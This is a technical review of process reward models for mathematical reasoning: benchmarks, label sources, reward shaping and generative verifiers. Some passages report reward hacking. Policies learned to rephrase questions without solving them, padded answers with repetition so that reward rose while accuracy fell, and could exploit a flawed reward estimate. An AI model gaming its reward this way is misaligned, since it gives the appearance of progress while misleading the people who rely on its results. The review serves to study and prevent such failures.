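ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the earliest wrong step in a solution. For each of its 3,400 solutions, the model must return the number of that step or report that every step is correct. In one example, the task is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208° but then uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which leads to cos 28° instead of cos 152°. The model should return the number of the step that uses this identity. Later steps don't affect what the model should return, because it is often unclear whether a valid deduction from a false premise should count as correct.

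The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could consult reference solutions. Three of them labeled each solution, and Zheng and colleagues brought in one or two more when the first three disagreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mainly because no three annotators agreed, so the benchmark may leave out some of the hardest cases.

The metric combines two accuracies:

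F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the model names exactly the right step, and b is the share of sound solutions that it accepts in full. A model that accepts everything has a = 0 and b = 1, so its F1 is 0. On Omni-MATH, a PRM trained on PRM800K found the first mistake in 30% of flawed solutions and accepted 86% of sound ones, for an F1 of 44%.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that guessing the first wrong step in a flawed solution from position alone does no better than chance, even though first errors tend to come early. On GSM8K, the best accuracy from position was 19%, compared with 52% for a prompted 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On Omni-MATH, the figures were 23% and 33%.

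### Comparing rollout, model and human labels

Alibaba's Qwen team, which built ProcessBench, also used it to compare sources of step labels. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that the team had first trained PRMs on rollout labels for solutions to about 500,000 problems. None of these PRMs beat a majority vote when choosing among eight solutions.

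The researchers then trained PRMs on four sets of labels. A larger Qwen model judged the steps of the same 860,000 solutions they had labeled with rollouts, so those two rows of the table differ only in the labels. The best-of-8 figures are averages over seven problem sets.

| Source of labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9% |
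| Rollouts, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1% |
| Model judge, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5% |

A majority vote scored 66.2% on the same problems. The PRM trained on human labels did by far the best on ProcessBench, though it had the least training data. Its labels covered only MATH problems, but its advantage was largest on harder problems. On Omni-MATH, it scored 44.3%, compared with 19.8% for the PRM trained on Qwen's rollout labels. On GSM8K, the rollout-trained PRM scored higher, 74.0% to 68.2%.

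Math-Shepherd had found the opposite in 2023, when its PRM chose better MATH solutions than one trained on PRM800K. The paper attributed this to its dataset being four times as large and to PRM800K's solutions coming from GPT-4, which made them different from the ones the PRM had to judge. In Qwen's test, Math-Shepherd's data did slightly worse than PRM800K even at best-of-8.

As a remedy, the team kept a solution only if the rollouts and the model judge agreed on where its first error was. This removed about 60% of the data. A PRM trained on the rest did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

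On Qwen's data, soft and hard labels performed about equally before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. The team argues that a step is either correct or not, so a soft label of 0.4 on a correct step from a hard problem blurs the distinction. It also tried requiring at least two, three or more successes out of eight to label a step correct, and performance fell as the requirement rose. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, had found soft labels better, with 70.1% accuracy on a small set of steps against 63.3% for hard labels.

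### How best-of-n rewards outcome judging

In Qwen's comparison, PRMs trained on rollout labels beat those trained on human labels at best-of-8 but did much worse on ProcessBench. This can happen because best-of-n checks only the final answer of the chosen solution. Suppose a policy writes two solutions to a problem. One reaches the right answer through an invalid step, and the other is sound until an arithmetic slip in its last line. A PRM that catches both mistakes will tend to score the two solutions similarly. A PRM whose scores depend mostly on whether the final answer looks right will rank the first solution higher, and best-of-n will count that choice as a success.

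ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer but include wrong steps. Math-Shepherd's PRM found the error in an average of 14% of them across the four datasets, compared with 38% for a PRM trained on PRM800K.

The team also checked which step PRMs scored lowest, since the lowest score matters most when a developer multiplies step scores or takes the minimum. Four public PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually states the answer, so these models were working much like ORMs. A developer who picks PRMs by their best-of-n results will tend to favour such models.

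Best-of-n scores can reveal little about how well a model judges individual steps. The team's own 72-billion-parameter PRM, trained on filtered labels, scored 69.3% at best-of-8, and its ORM of the same size scored 68.9%, but on ProcessBench the PRM scored 78.3% and the ORM 38.9%.

### ProcessBench scores since 2024

The table lists average F1 scores for PRMs and for general language models prompted to check solutions.

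| Model | Type | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | PRM, rollout labels | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K | PRM, human labels | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted model | 61.9% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted reasoning model | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM, filtered labels | 73.5% |
| GPRM-14B | PRM that writes an analysis | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM, filtered labels | 78.3% |
| o1-mini | Prompted reasoning model | 87.9% |

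Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) released GPRM, the newest of these models, in November 2026. Their comparison leaves out Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM, which scores higher but is about five times as large. o1-mini, a model from 2024, has the top score in their comparison, at 87.9%. They did not test any frontier model from 2026, so the current limit may be higher.

Unlike a standard PRM, GPRM also takes as input the steps after the one it is judging and its own judgments of the earlier steps. In one test, the model misplaced the first error in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and in 15.7% with them. Many of the steps it wrongly marked without them were exploratory detours that later reasoning justified.

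Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, give a more general reason to read ahead. A mistake can look plausible where it occurs and become visible only when a later step relies on it, so a checker that stops at the first step it rejects may flag the wrong one. They prove that two solutions can pass and fail the same checks against earlier steps yet go wrong at different steps. Their method also checks whether each step can support the next one, then traces any problem back to its most likely source. Reading ahead takes more computation when a PRM guides a search, because the policy must finish each candidate solution before the PRM can score its next step.

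### Reasoning State Propagation

Reasoning models often notice and correct their own mistakes. PRM800K has few examples of this, since labeling usually stopped at the first error. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, model recovery explicitly. Their PRM treats the reasoning after each step as either valid or containing an unresolved error. For every step, it predicts a break probability, which is the chance that the step spoils valid reasoning, and a repair probability, which is the chance that it fixes invalid reasoning. Then

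valid after = valid before × (1 − break) + (1 − valid before) × repair

where "valid before" and "valid after" are the probabilities that the reasoning is valid before and after the step. The reasoning starts out valid with probability 1. Suppose that a policy makes a likely mistake at step 2 and seems to correct it at step 3.

| Step | Break | Repair | Valid after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
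| 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

If repair were impossible, the last value would be 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.34. OpenAI used this product rule for PRM800K scores.

The formula lets the PRM learn from both step labels and final-answer labels. Step labels train the probability of validity after each labeled step, and final-answer labels train the probability after the last step. Because the last probability depends on every earlier break and repair, a final-answer label also adjusts the predictions for earlier steps. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K and added three solutions with final-answer labels for every solution with step labels.

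They compared their PRM with Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM and with a standard PRM that learned from the same mixture of labels but scored each partial solution separately. In the beam-search test, the policy generated several candidate next steps for each of four partial solutions, and the PRM chose which four extended solutions to keep. In the reinforcement-learning test, step scores replaced the final-answer reward only when all eight sampled answers to a prompt were wrong.

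| Test | State propagation | Qwen's PRM | Same labels, separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, accuracy | 71.9% | 66.3% | 68.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, accuracy | 65.4% | 63.3% | 63.1% |
| Best-of-n, accuracy | 74.4% | 74.1% | 73.6% |
| ProcessBench, F1 | 65.8% | 70.5% | 61.5% |

The advantage over Qwen's PRM was 5.6 points in beam search and 2.1 in reinforcement learning. More than half of the 2.1 points came from one of six benchmarks, the AIME competition, where accuracy was 38.9%, compared with 31.1% for Qwen's PRM. Reinforcement learning with final-answer rewards alone reached 63.0%, so Qwen's PRM added almost nothing. Qwen's PRM was still better at finding the first error.

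The two PRMs also start from different base models, so the last column is a fairer test of the method. Against the baseline in that column, state propagation gained 3.0 points in beam search, 2.3 in reinforcement learning and 4.3 on ProcessBench, but only 0.8 at best-of-n.

Gan and colleagues then disabled parts of the method. Fixing the repair probability at zero lowered the score by 3.3 points in beam search and 2.2 in reinforcement learning. Stopping the final-answer labels from adjusting earlier steps lowered it by 6.7 and 1.2 points, respectively.

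The trained model, however, mostly scores each partial solution afresh. The quantity 1 − break − repair, which measures how much the probability of validity after a step depends on the probability before it, had a median of only 0.09. At a typical step, changing the earlier reasoning from certainly invalid to certainly valid would therefore raise the next probability by only nine percentage points.

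## Process advantage verifiers: rewarding progress

A partial solution may have a good chance of success because of its latest step or despite it. Suppose a beam search has room for one more partial solution and must choose between one of each kind.

| Partial solution | Chance of success before the latest step | Chance after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |

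A PRM trained on soft rollout labels would keep A, because it scores the chance of success after the step. But A's latest step did slight harm, while B's was a clear improvement. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, propose rewarding each step for its progress, which is its advantage measured under a second policy, the prover:

progress = V_μ(after) − V_μ(before)

where μ is the prover and V_μ is its chance of reaching the right answer, estimated from rollouts. A fall from 0.75 to 0.25, as at step 3 of the Math-Shepherd example, earns −0.50. A process advantage verifier (PAV) is a PRM that learns to predict this number, so using it requires no further rollouts.

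The full score of a step also includes the policy's own prospects:

score = V_π(after) + α · ( V_μ(after) − V_μ(before) )

where π is the policy and α sets the weight of progress. If the figures in the table held for both policies, B would overtake A once α exceeded 1. In reinforcement learning, the final-answer reward supplies the first term.

This definition differs from the human labels in PRM800K, which mark whether a step is correct. A correct step makes no progress if it only restates the question, and a clumsy or even incorrect step can earn credit if the prover does better after it. Rewarding progress also lets the policy learn from the good steps in a failed solution, whereas an outcome reward penalizes them all equally.

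### Choosing the prover

Using the policy as its own prover adds nothing in reinforcement learning. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO compare a step with the alternatives at the same point. V_π(before) is the same for all of them, so on average it has no effect on the update. That leaves (1 + α) · V_π(after), which is the ordinary signal multiplied by a constant.

Progress is close to zero with a very weak prover, which fails both before and after almost every step, and with a very strong one, which succeeds both times. Setlur and colleagues mostly used best-of-K provers, which sample K solutions from the policy and keep the best. If the policy's chance of success is p and the prover always picks a correct solution when there is one, the prover's chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table shows the progress for a step that raises p from 0.10 to 0.20.

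| K | Prover's chance before | Prover's chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The best K depends on how hard the problem is for the policy. If a step raises p from 0.50 to 0.70, progress is only 0.05 with K = 4, compared with 0.20 when measured by the policy's own chances.

A strong prover does more harm if the reward is V_μ(after) itself instead of the change in V_μ. The prover can still solve the problem after a step that rephrases the question, so that step earns almost the full reward. The policies that Setlur and colleagues trained on this reward learned to rephrase the question and never solved it.

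They also prove a lower bound on how much one update improves the policy, assuming that the values are exact and that the probability of each step can be adjusted separately. The bound rises when the prover's progress values vary more across the policy's possible next steps, and falls when those values conflict with the policy's own advantages. A prover weaker than the policy can still have values that vary enough and don't conflict, so it can help the policy improve, which a weaker teacher usually can't do when the policy learns by imitation.

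A small simulation shows the same pattern. The policy had to produce a sequence from a vocabulary of 15 tokens, and the outcome reward was 1 only if the sequence contained the whole of a hidden subsequence. With a suitable prover, the policy reached 100% accuracy in 350 iterations and needed about a tenth as many samples to learn as with the outcome reward alone. Provers that were much too strong or too weak gave progress values near zero and helped little.

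### Search and reinforcement-learning results

For the search experiments, Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH. A beam search guided by the combined score was 8 to 10 points more accurate than best-of-n sampling with an ORM. It also needed less computation to match the ORM's best-of-128 accuracy, although the paper gives the reduction as 1.5 to 5 times in its abstract and 5 to 10 times in its results.

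That comparison changes both the search method and the reward. Two narrower tests on the 9-billion-parameter model keep the search method fixed, and progress helped in both. With best-of-128 sampling, replacing the ORM with the PAV score gained about 4 points. With beam search, adding progress to the policy's chance of success made the search about eight times as efficient.

The choice of prover affected results as the theory predicts. For the 2-billion-parameter policy, a best-of-4 prover did better than a best-of-2 or best-of-32 prover. When the three Gemma models served as provers for one another, the 27-billion-parameter policy did better with the 9-billion-parameter prover than when it served as its own prover.

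The reinforcement-learning experiments used the two smaller models. Training with PAV rewards raised accuracy by 11 points for the 2-billion-parameter model and 15 for the 9-billion-parameter one, in both cases more than 7 points better than training with outcome rewards alone. PAV training also reached the outcome-trained policy's accuracy about six times as fast. Math-Shepherd's step rewards had improved accuracy by only about two points over an ORM, though on different models.

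The best prover for both policies was the original 2-billion-parameter model, which they overtook within a few updates. PAV training also kept the policy's solutions more varied. With 64 or more samples per problem, the outcome-trained 2-billion-parameter policy was less likely than the model before reinforcement learning to produce at least one right answer. The PAV-trained policy stayed more than 7 points ahead of the outcome-trained one at every sample size up to 128.

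These experiments measured success by final answers, so they do not show whether rewarding progress makes the reasoning sounder. A PAV does not necessarily penalise a false step if the prover usually recovers from it.

### Potential-based reward shaping

Adding rewards along the way can change which policy is best. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a program learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. It received a reward for moving towards the goal but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

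Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that avoids this. They take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and pay the learner the difference in potential at each step:

new reward = old reward + γ · Φ(after) − Φ(before)

Here γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Setting γ = 1, as is usual for written answers, makes the cancellation easy to see. Over T steps, the extra rewards add up to

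(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_T₋₁) = Φ_T − Φ₀

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Suppose Φ is the chance of success while a solution is unfinished and 0 once it is finished.

| Step | Φ before | Φ after | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | +0.15 |
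| 4, the last | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Total | | | −0.60 |

Any other finished solution to this problem also receives −0.60 in total, because it starts at 0.60 and ends at 0. If the final reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a right solution now earns 0.40 and a wrong one −0.60. The gap is still 1, so the best policy is unchanged.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the total return with the extra rewards as the original return plus γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀. In a task that never ends, discounting makes γᵀΦ_T vanish. But written solutions end, so the extra rewards will favour some of them unless Φ has the same value for all finished solutions.

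Individual steps around a loop can still earn positive extra rewards. But *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the total extra reward is the same for every policy, so looping cannot raise it. Apart from rescalings of the original reward, differences of potential are the only extra step rewards that preserve the best policy in every environment.

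Shaping can still change how fast a policy learns. Wiewiora (2011) proves that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based rewards produce the same updates as using the potential as the learner's initial value estimate, so a good potential helps in the same way as a good initial estimate.

Many step rewards lack the guarantee. If a policy's reward is the sum of a PRM's correctness scores for each step, ten steps at 0.90 total 9.0 and three total 2.7, which favours padding. Adding up the chances of success after each step can favour a wrong answer. A wrong solution with chances of 0.9, 0.9 and finally 0 totals 1.8, while a correct one with chances of 0.2, 0.4 and finally 1 totals 1.6. Adding up the changes in these chances instead would favour the correct solution.

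PAV training also gives up the guarantee, although it uses differences. If each step received credit for all the progress from that point on, the sum would be R − V_μ(before), where R is the final reward. V_μ(before) is the same for every possible next step, so the prover would have no effect on the average update. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step with only its own progress. This lets the prover influence learning, but the influence can be harmful. If the policy can finish proofs by induction and the prover cannot, a large α could train the policy to avoid induction.

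### When outcomes are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, outcome labels contain nearly enough information to learn which steps are good. Without that information, developers would have to collect step labels. They consider a fixed dataset of solutions from one policy, each labeled only with its total reward. Their method fits a step-reward function so that its values add up as closely as possible to the recorded totals, then passes those step rewards to an ordinary learning algorithm.

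For any policy, the error in its predicted total reward is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √( C · log(M/δ) / n )

where H is the number of steps, M is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the evaluated policy takes a particular step in a particular state and how often the data-collecting policy does. The theorem also requires the true reward function to be one of the candidates.

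Earlier analyses often compared the probabilities of whole solutions, and those ratios can be enormous. Suppose a robot makes 20 moves, choosing left or right at random each time, and its state is just the number of moves it has made. A policy that always goes left makes each of its moves twice as often as the random policy does, so C = 2, but it follows its complete path 2²⁰ (about a million) times as often.

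The proof has to rule out step errors that cancel, such as +0.5 early in a solution and −0.5 later. When many paths pass through the same state, if the error accumulated before that state differed between paths, the errors in the totals would differ too. The totals therefore limit how wrong the step rewards can be on either side of a well-visited state.

Text has no such shared states, because the state is everything written so far, and two solutions never merge once they differ. The last state contains nearly the whole solution, so C becomes as large as the ratio for whole solutions. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for DPO applied to tokens. Their strongest result therefore applies better to robots than to language models.

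Even with good coverage, the bound allows the amount of data to grow with the cube of the number of steps, so doubling the steps could require eight times as many solutions. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from the algorithms rather than from a lack of information in outcomes. This is a reason to try better algorithms before paying for step labels, although current algorithms may still learn faster from them. The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the rewards that step labels would reveal. This assumption fails when a final-answer check accepts faulty reasoning, so the theorem does not apply to DeepMind's finding that solutions with wrong steps can reach right answers.

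A second theorem in the same work supports the use of progress. For any fixed prover, the total progress of a policy's steps over a solution equals, on average, the policy's expected reward minus the prover's. The prover's expected reward is constant, so the policy with the most total progress on average also has the highest expected reward. Using chances of success as rewards has no such guarantee. Jia and colleagues construct a problem where doing so leads to a policy that loses at least a third of the maximum possible reward.

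Their main theorem does not cover exploration, because the dataset is fixed in advance. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that gathers its own data. Its algorithm learns from outcomes using a number of samples that grows with H³ and a related measure of coverage. However, the paper also constructs a two-step problem with d reward parameters in which outcome feedback requires a number of samples exponential in d, whereas a number proportional to d² is enough with step rewards.

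The general algorithm of Chen and colleagues is also impractical for large models because it has to solve a nested optimisation problem at every round. A simpler version works when each action has only one possible result, as when a policy adds a step to a text. Chen and colleagues also show that the shortcut of fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can prevent the learner from ever collecting the data needed to correct the model.

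### PQM: ranking the steps of one solution

Standard PRM training asks a separate yes-or-no question about each step. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, train on the order of the steps within a solution instead. Their model is called the process Q-value model (PQM), after the term Q-value for the expected reward after an action. Under a near-ideal policy, they argue, each further correct step should raise the chance of success, and each further wrong step should lower it. There should also be a large gap between the two groups:

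later wrong steps < first wrong step ≪ start < first correct step < later correct steps

They checked this on 256 solutions, using Llama-3.1-70B in place of the ideal policy. Its chance of success was generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones.

The loss adapts the Plackett-Luce likelihood, with steps in place of answers. For the correct step in position t, it is

−log [ exp(Q_t) / ( 1 + exp(Q₁) + … + exp(Q_t) + Σ exp(Q_w + ζ) ) ]

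where Q₁ to Q_t are the scores of the correct steps so far, the 1 stands for the start, whose score is fixed at 0, and the sum covers all wrong steps w. The loss averages such terms over the correct steps and the start. The margin ζ makes wrong steps count as if their scores were higher, so training has to push them further down.

Suppose two correct steps score 0.5 and 1.0 and two wrong ones score −1 and −2. Without a margin, the second correct step has a probability of 0.46 and a loss of 0.77. With a margin of ζ = 4, its probability falls to 0.08 and its loss rises to 2.49, even though the steps are already in the right order.

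Li and Li trained their models on Math-Shepherd's data. For each of 500 MATH problems, they chose among 128 solutions by comparing each solution's lowest step score.

| Policy | ORM | Yes-or-no PRM | PQM, ζ = 2 | PQM, ζ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 38.2% | 42.0% | 41.2% | 44.6% |
| MuggleMath-13B | 28.2% | 37.0% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 43.2% | 39.8% | 51.4% | 47.8% |

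The largest gain, from 39.8% to 51.4%, is unusual. The yes-or-no PRM got worse on that policy as the number of samples grew. On the other two policies, the smaller margin gave worse results than the yes-or-no PRM. With ζ = 4 for all three policies, the gains were 2.6, 2.0 and 8.0 points.

Both the margin and leaving wrong steps unranked improved the score. In a test with slightly less training data, a full ranking with no margin scored 37.4% on the Llama solutions, the same as taking a single sample. Ranking only the correct steps raised this to 46.6%, and adding a margin of 2 raised it to 50.4%. Math-Shepherd's data marks every step after the first mistake as wrong without checking it, so a model trained to rank those steps fits noise.

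In one example of the margin's effect, a solution to x = √(11 − 2x) + 4 contained a sign error in its fourth step. The yes-or-no PRM's score fell from 0.85 to 0.63 at that step, while PQM's, converted to a probability, fell from 0.48 to 0.004. PQM fixes the starting value at 0, which corresponds to a 50% chance of success on every problem, easy or hard, so its 0.48 for a sound partial solution is not a real estimate of success. PQM's scores are therefore better suited to locating errors within a solution than to comparing solutions to different problems.

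### Conditional reward modeling

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a model whose scores have the same meaning in every solution. Their conditional reward model (CRM) predicts h(t), the probability that step t is the first to go wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that the whole solution is right is

S(T) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(T))

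This is the product that OpenAI used to combine PRM800K scores. Taking logarithms turns it into a sum, so each step can receive the reward log(1 − h(t)). For steps with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.90 of being right, the rewards are −0.05, −0.11, −1.20 and −0.11. They add up to −1.47, the logarithm of 0.23, which is the product of the four probabilities.

For a right solution, the training loss is −log S(T). For a wrong one whose first mistake is at step z, it is

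−log( 1 − S(T) ) − log[ h(z) · (1 − h(1)) · … · (1 − h(z − 1)) ]

The second term is the ordinary step loss for labels that stop at the first mistake. If the third step in the example is the mistake, this term is 0.51, the same as for a standard PRM. The first term adds 0.26 and trains the model to recognize that the whole solution is wrong.

The method depends mainly on its ordinary component, the labels for the first mistake, and the link to the outcome cannot replace them. Removing these labels lowered accuracy in choosing among 128 solutions to MATH problems from 56.6% to 38.2%, below the 44.8% of a majority vote.

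Zhang and colleagues retrained the rival reward models on the same Math-Shepherd data. The first three rows of the table show accuracy on MATH, and the last shows the average over six mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning without final-answer checks.

| Test | ORM | Standard PRM | PQM | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 128, Qwen2.5-3B | 49.2% | 54.6% | 55.8% | 56.6% |
| Best of 128, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.6% | 47.6% | 48.4% | 50.6% |
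| Beam search, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 60.7% | 60.1% | 61.1% | 64.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | – | 36.9% | 36.6% | 48.5% |

PQM's lead over a standard PRM was only about one point here, far less than in Li and Li's own tests. CRM's advantage was small in best-of-n but large in reinforcement learning. Policies trained with the standard PRM or PQM filled their answers with repetition, and their measured reward rose while their accuracy fell. This did not happen with CRM, and one likely reason is that its step rewards are never above zero, so an extra sentence cannot raise the total. But this also gives the policy an incentive to leave steps out.

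CRM even beat training on final-answer checks, which averaged 43.7%, and combining the two averaged 49.7%. Nearly half of CRM's lead over final-answer checks came from AIME 2024, where it solved 13 of 30 problems, compared with 9.

Zhang and colleagues derive the step reward from potential-based shaping, with log S(t) as the potential. Shaping's guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same does not cover their training without final-answer checks, because there is no other reward to shape and the potential of a finished solution, log S(T), differs between solutions. The policy therefore maximises the model's estimate of the probability that the solution is right, divided among the steps. If that estimate is wrong, the policy can exploit it as it could exploit an ORM.

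Both PQM and CRM also assume that a solution cannot recover after its first mistake, so they penalise a policy that notices an error and corrects it. Gan and colleagues, whose own model includes a repair probability, tested a version of CRM with an added outcome loss. In beam search it averaged 62.3%, 6.6 points below a standard PRM trained on the same mixture of labels. In reinforcement learning it reached 61.1%, 1.9 points below training on final-answer rewards alone.

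## Verifiers that write out their checks

PQM and CRM changed how a PRM learns its step scores, but both are still classifiers that score every step of a solution in a single pass, so they do no more checking on a subtle inequality than on a restated question. A generative PRM is a language model that writes an analysis of each step before giving a verdict.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, distinguish three designs. A classifier has a special output layer that returns the score. A direct generative PRM keeps the language model's ordinary output and predicts the word "Yes" or "No" straight after the step, and the probability of "Yes" is the score. Math-Shepherd's PRM already worked much like this, with two marker tokens. In the third design the model writes an analysis v before its verdict:

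score = P( "Yes" | problem, steps so far, v )

Because the model samples its analysis, a second attempt at the same step may end in a different verdict. A developer can therefore draw N analyses and average their scores:

score = (1/N) · Σ P( "Yes" | problem, steps so far, vᵢ )

Suppose four analyses of a flawed step end with probabilities of 0.98, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.04. The average is 0.27, so the PRM rejects the step at a threshold of 0.5, although the first analysis alone would have accepted it. Individual probabilities tend to be close to 0 or 1, so the average is roughly the share of analyses that approve the step.

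This lets the developer use more computation on a hard step, either by having the model write a longer analysis or by taking a majority vote over several. Extra analyses help only if the model is usually right. If each analysis is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of seven is right 87% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 29% of the time. Analyses from one model also tend to contain the same mistakes, which makes the real benefit smaller.

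### GenPRM: analysis plus code

GenPRM's labels start from rollouts, but they compare the chance of success after a step with the chance before it:

relative progress = (success rate after the step) / (success rate before it)

A step counts as correct if this ratio is at least 0.8. In the Math-Shepherd example, step 3 lowered the success rate from 0.75 to 0.25, a ratio of 0.33, so the step counts as wrong even though its hard label was "good". Unlike the difference that Setlur and colleagues used, the ratio adjusts for difficulty. A drop of 0.05 fails the test if the success rate was 0.10 before the step, but passes if it was 0.80.

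Ratios of small numbers are noisy, so Zhao and colleagues ran 128 rollouts per step on the hardest problems and 32 on the easiest. Even with 128 rollouts, a success rate of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.027, so a harmless step can easily fall below the threshold by chance.

A larger model, QwQ-32B, then wrote an analysis of each step and a Python script to test it, and saw the script's output before judging the step. The researchers discarded every solution in which a model judge's verdict on any step differed from the relative-progress label. This removed about half the data. They fine-tuned models of three sizes on the remaining 23,000 examples, all from MATH problems. The table gives F1 scores on ProcessBench, the test of finding the first wrong step.

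| Model | One analysis | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| GenPRM 1.5B | 57.3% | 63.4% |
| GenPRM 7B | 75.2% | 80.5% |
| GenPRM 32B | 77.6% | 82.6% |
| Same data, verdict only, 7B | 60.0% | – |
| Qwen's classifier, 7B | 73.5% | – |
| Qwen's classifier, 72B | 78.3% | – |

At 7 billion parameters, GenPRM scored 15 points higher than the verdict-only model. This comparison best isolates the effect of writing out the check, because both models were trained on the same data. GenPRM's lead over Qwen's 7B classifier was much smaller until GenPRM averaged eight analyses, which also took it past the 72B classifier. QwQ-32B, which generated the training analyses, scores 83.7% with prompting alone, so much of GenPRM's achievement is transferring a large model's checking ability to smaller ones.

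Most of the benefit comes from the written analysis. With eight samples, the 7B model scored 79.3% when it wrote only the analysis and 80.5% when it also wrote and ran code. The new labels added about two points to the 73.2% that hard labels gave with a single analysis. But Zhao and colleagues compared several thresholds on ProcessBench, and thresholds of 0.5 and 1.0 gave only 73.5% and 72.3%, so some of that gain may come from choosing the threshold that scored best on that benchmark.

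### ThinkPRM: a hundredth of the human labels

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, asked how many human labels a generative PRM needs. They first prompted reasoning models, which already write long chains of thought, to check solutions, but the results were poor. Changing a few words of the instructions moved the F1 score by three or four points, and many outputs contained no usable verdict because the model solved the problem from scratch, repeated itself or reached its length limit.

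To fix this, they had a reasoning model write many checks of PRM800K solutions and kept those whose verdict on every step matched the human label. They stopped at 1,000 checks, which cover about 8,000 step labels, and fine-tuned on these checks to produce ThinkPRM. The baseline was a classifier built on the same model and trained on all 712,000 labels.

On ProcessBench, ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher. Outside mathematics, when each PRM chose among sampled answers, it led by 8 points on physics and 4.5 on programming. The physics test had only 86 questions and the programming test 200 problems, so these leads amount to about seven questions and nine problems. The advantage was largest on difficult problems, as one would expect if the written reasoning helps.

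ThinkPRM saves on human labels but not on training as a whole, because its reasoning ability comes from models that other developers had trained at great expense. The 8,000 labels are used mainly to train it to apply that ability in a usable form. It is also far from the best generative PRM. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 59.1% in later tests on all of ProcessBench.

The step labels still mattered as a filter. Khalifa and colleagues built a second training set by keeping every check whose last verdict matched whether the final answer was right, regardless of its verdicts on the other steps. This set was twice as large as one filtered by step labels, but the PRM trained on it was much worse.

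### TIPS: rewarding only the final judgment

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained a strong PRM without any step labels. In their method, TIPS, a model reads a solution and writes an analysis, a label for each step and a prediction of whether the final answer is right. The reward is 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels.

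Training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same input and gives each an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average. If six of eight responses judge the outcome correctly, the average reward is 0.75, so each correct response has an advantage of +0.25 and each incorrect one −0.75. Every token in a response, including the step labels, gets that response's advantage. The mathematics training used 3,200 solutions, once each.

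| Model, 4 billion parameters | ProcessBench F1 before | After TIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Instruct | 63.8% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 60.3% | 85.2% |

The second result beats every trained PRM in the comparison, as well as the prompted GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (79.3%), but not o1-mini (87.9%). Two earlier methods that also learned step scores from outcomes, but didn't write out their checks, reached only 45.3% and 41.5% with about 60 times as much data. In best-of-8 selection, the Thinking model improved only from 72.8% to 73.3%.

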